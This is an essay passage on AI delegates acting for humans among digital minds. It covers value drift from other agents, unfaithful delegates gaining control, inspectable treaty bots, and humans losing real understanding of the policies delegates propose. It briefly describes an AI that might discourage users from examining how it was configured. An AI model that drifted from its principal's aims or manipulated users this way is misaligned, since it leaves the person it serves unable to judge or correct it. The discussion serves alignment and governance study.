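To represent the woman well, her delegate has to understand the society it works in, and it may absorb that society's attitudes. If she spoke to it for an hour each calendar day, and it listened to other digital minds for two hours each subjective day, it would hear about 9,000 words from her and 18 million from them per calendar day. Experiments on norms among AI agents suggest that interacting with other agents can change an agent's behaviour. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which used much older models, warns that agents' memories deteriorate in long simulations and that their behaviour may become more uniform.

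Saved states and separately built rivals would reduce this danger, but both work only if the first version was faithful. If nobody can build an AI that reliably pursues a person's aims, appointing delegates would give unfaithful systems direct control of what they were supposed to protect. Defenders can reply that the other remedies also need trustworthy AI, for example to inspect data centres for minds that exceed a speed cap, but an inspector that only reports violations needs much less authority than a negotiator.

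Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when two sides differ in skill, the less skilled side could design a treaty bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, so that neither has to accept a bot with hidden features it cannot detect. Humans could similarly build delegates simple enough for them to understand. This plan would fail if such simple delegates could not keep up with digital politicians.

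### Power without understanding

Even faithful delegates might leave humans "only nominally in charge", in Schneier's phrase, if humans could not understand the policies the delegates proposed. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same worry about politicians who rely on AI advisers. People could also choose the wrong advisers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman worries that some would use AI to protect their political or religious beliefs from evidence, and that the AI might then discourage them from thinking about how it had been set up. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve people's understanding, because honest systems would prove themselves through results and make false claims much easier to expose.

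People already rely on doctors and lawyers whose reasoning they cannot check. They keep some control by judging results, asking for second opinions and going elsewhere. The woman could do the same with a delegate that managed her dividends, because she would see every month whether the money had arrived. She would find it much harder to judge a constitutional compromise her delegate accepted today that might cost her the dividends in thirty years.

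Christiano has described the choice people face when an AI recommends something for reasons they can't follow. They can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and give up every plan they can't understand. A woman who only wants her income to continue could refuse often without losing much. Humans competing with digital minds for influence would be at a disadvantage if they did the same, because their rivals could use the strategies they turned down.
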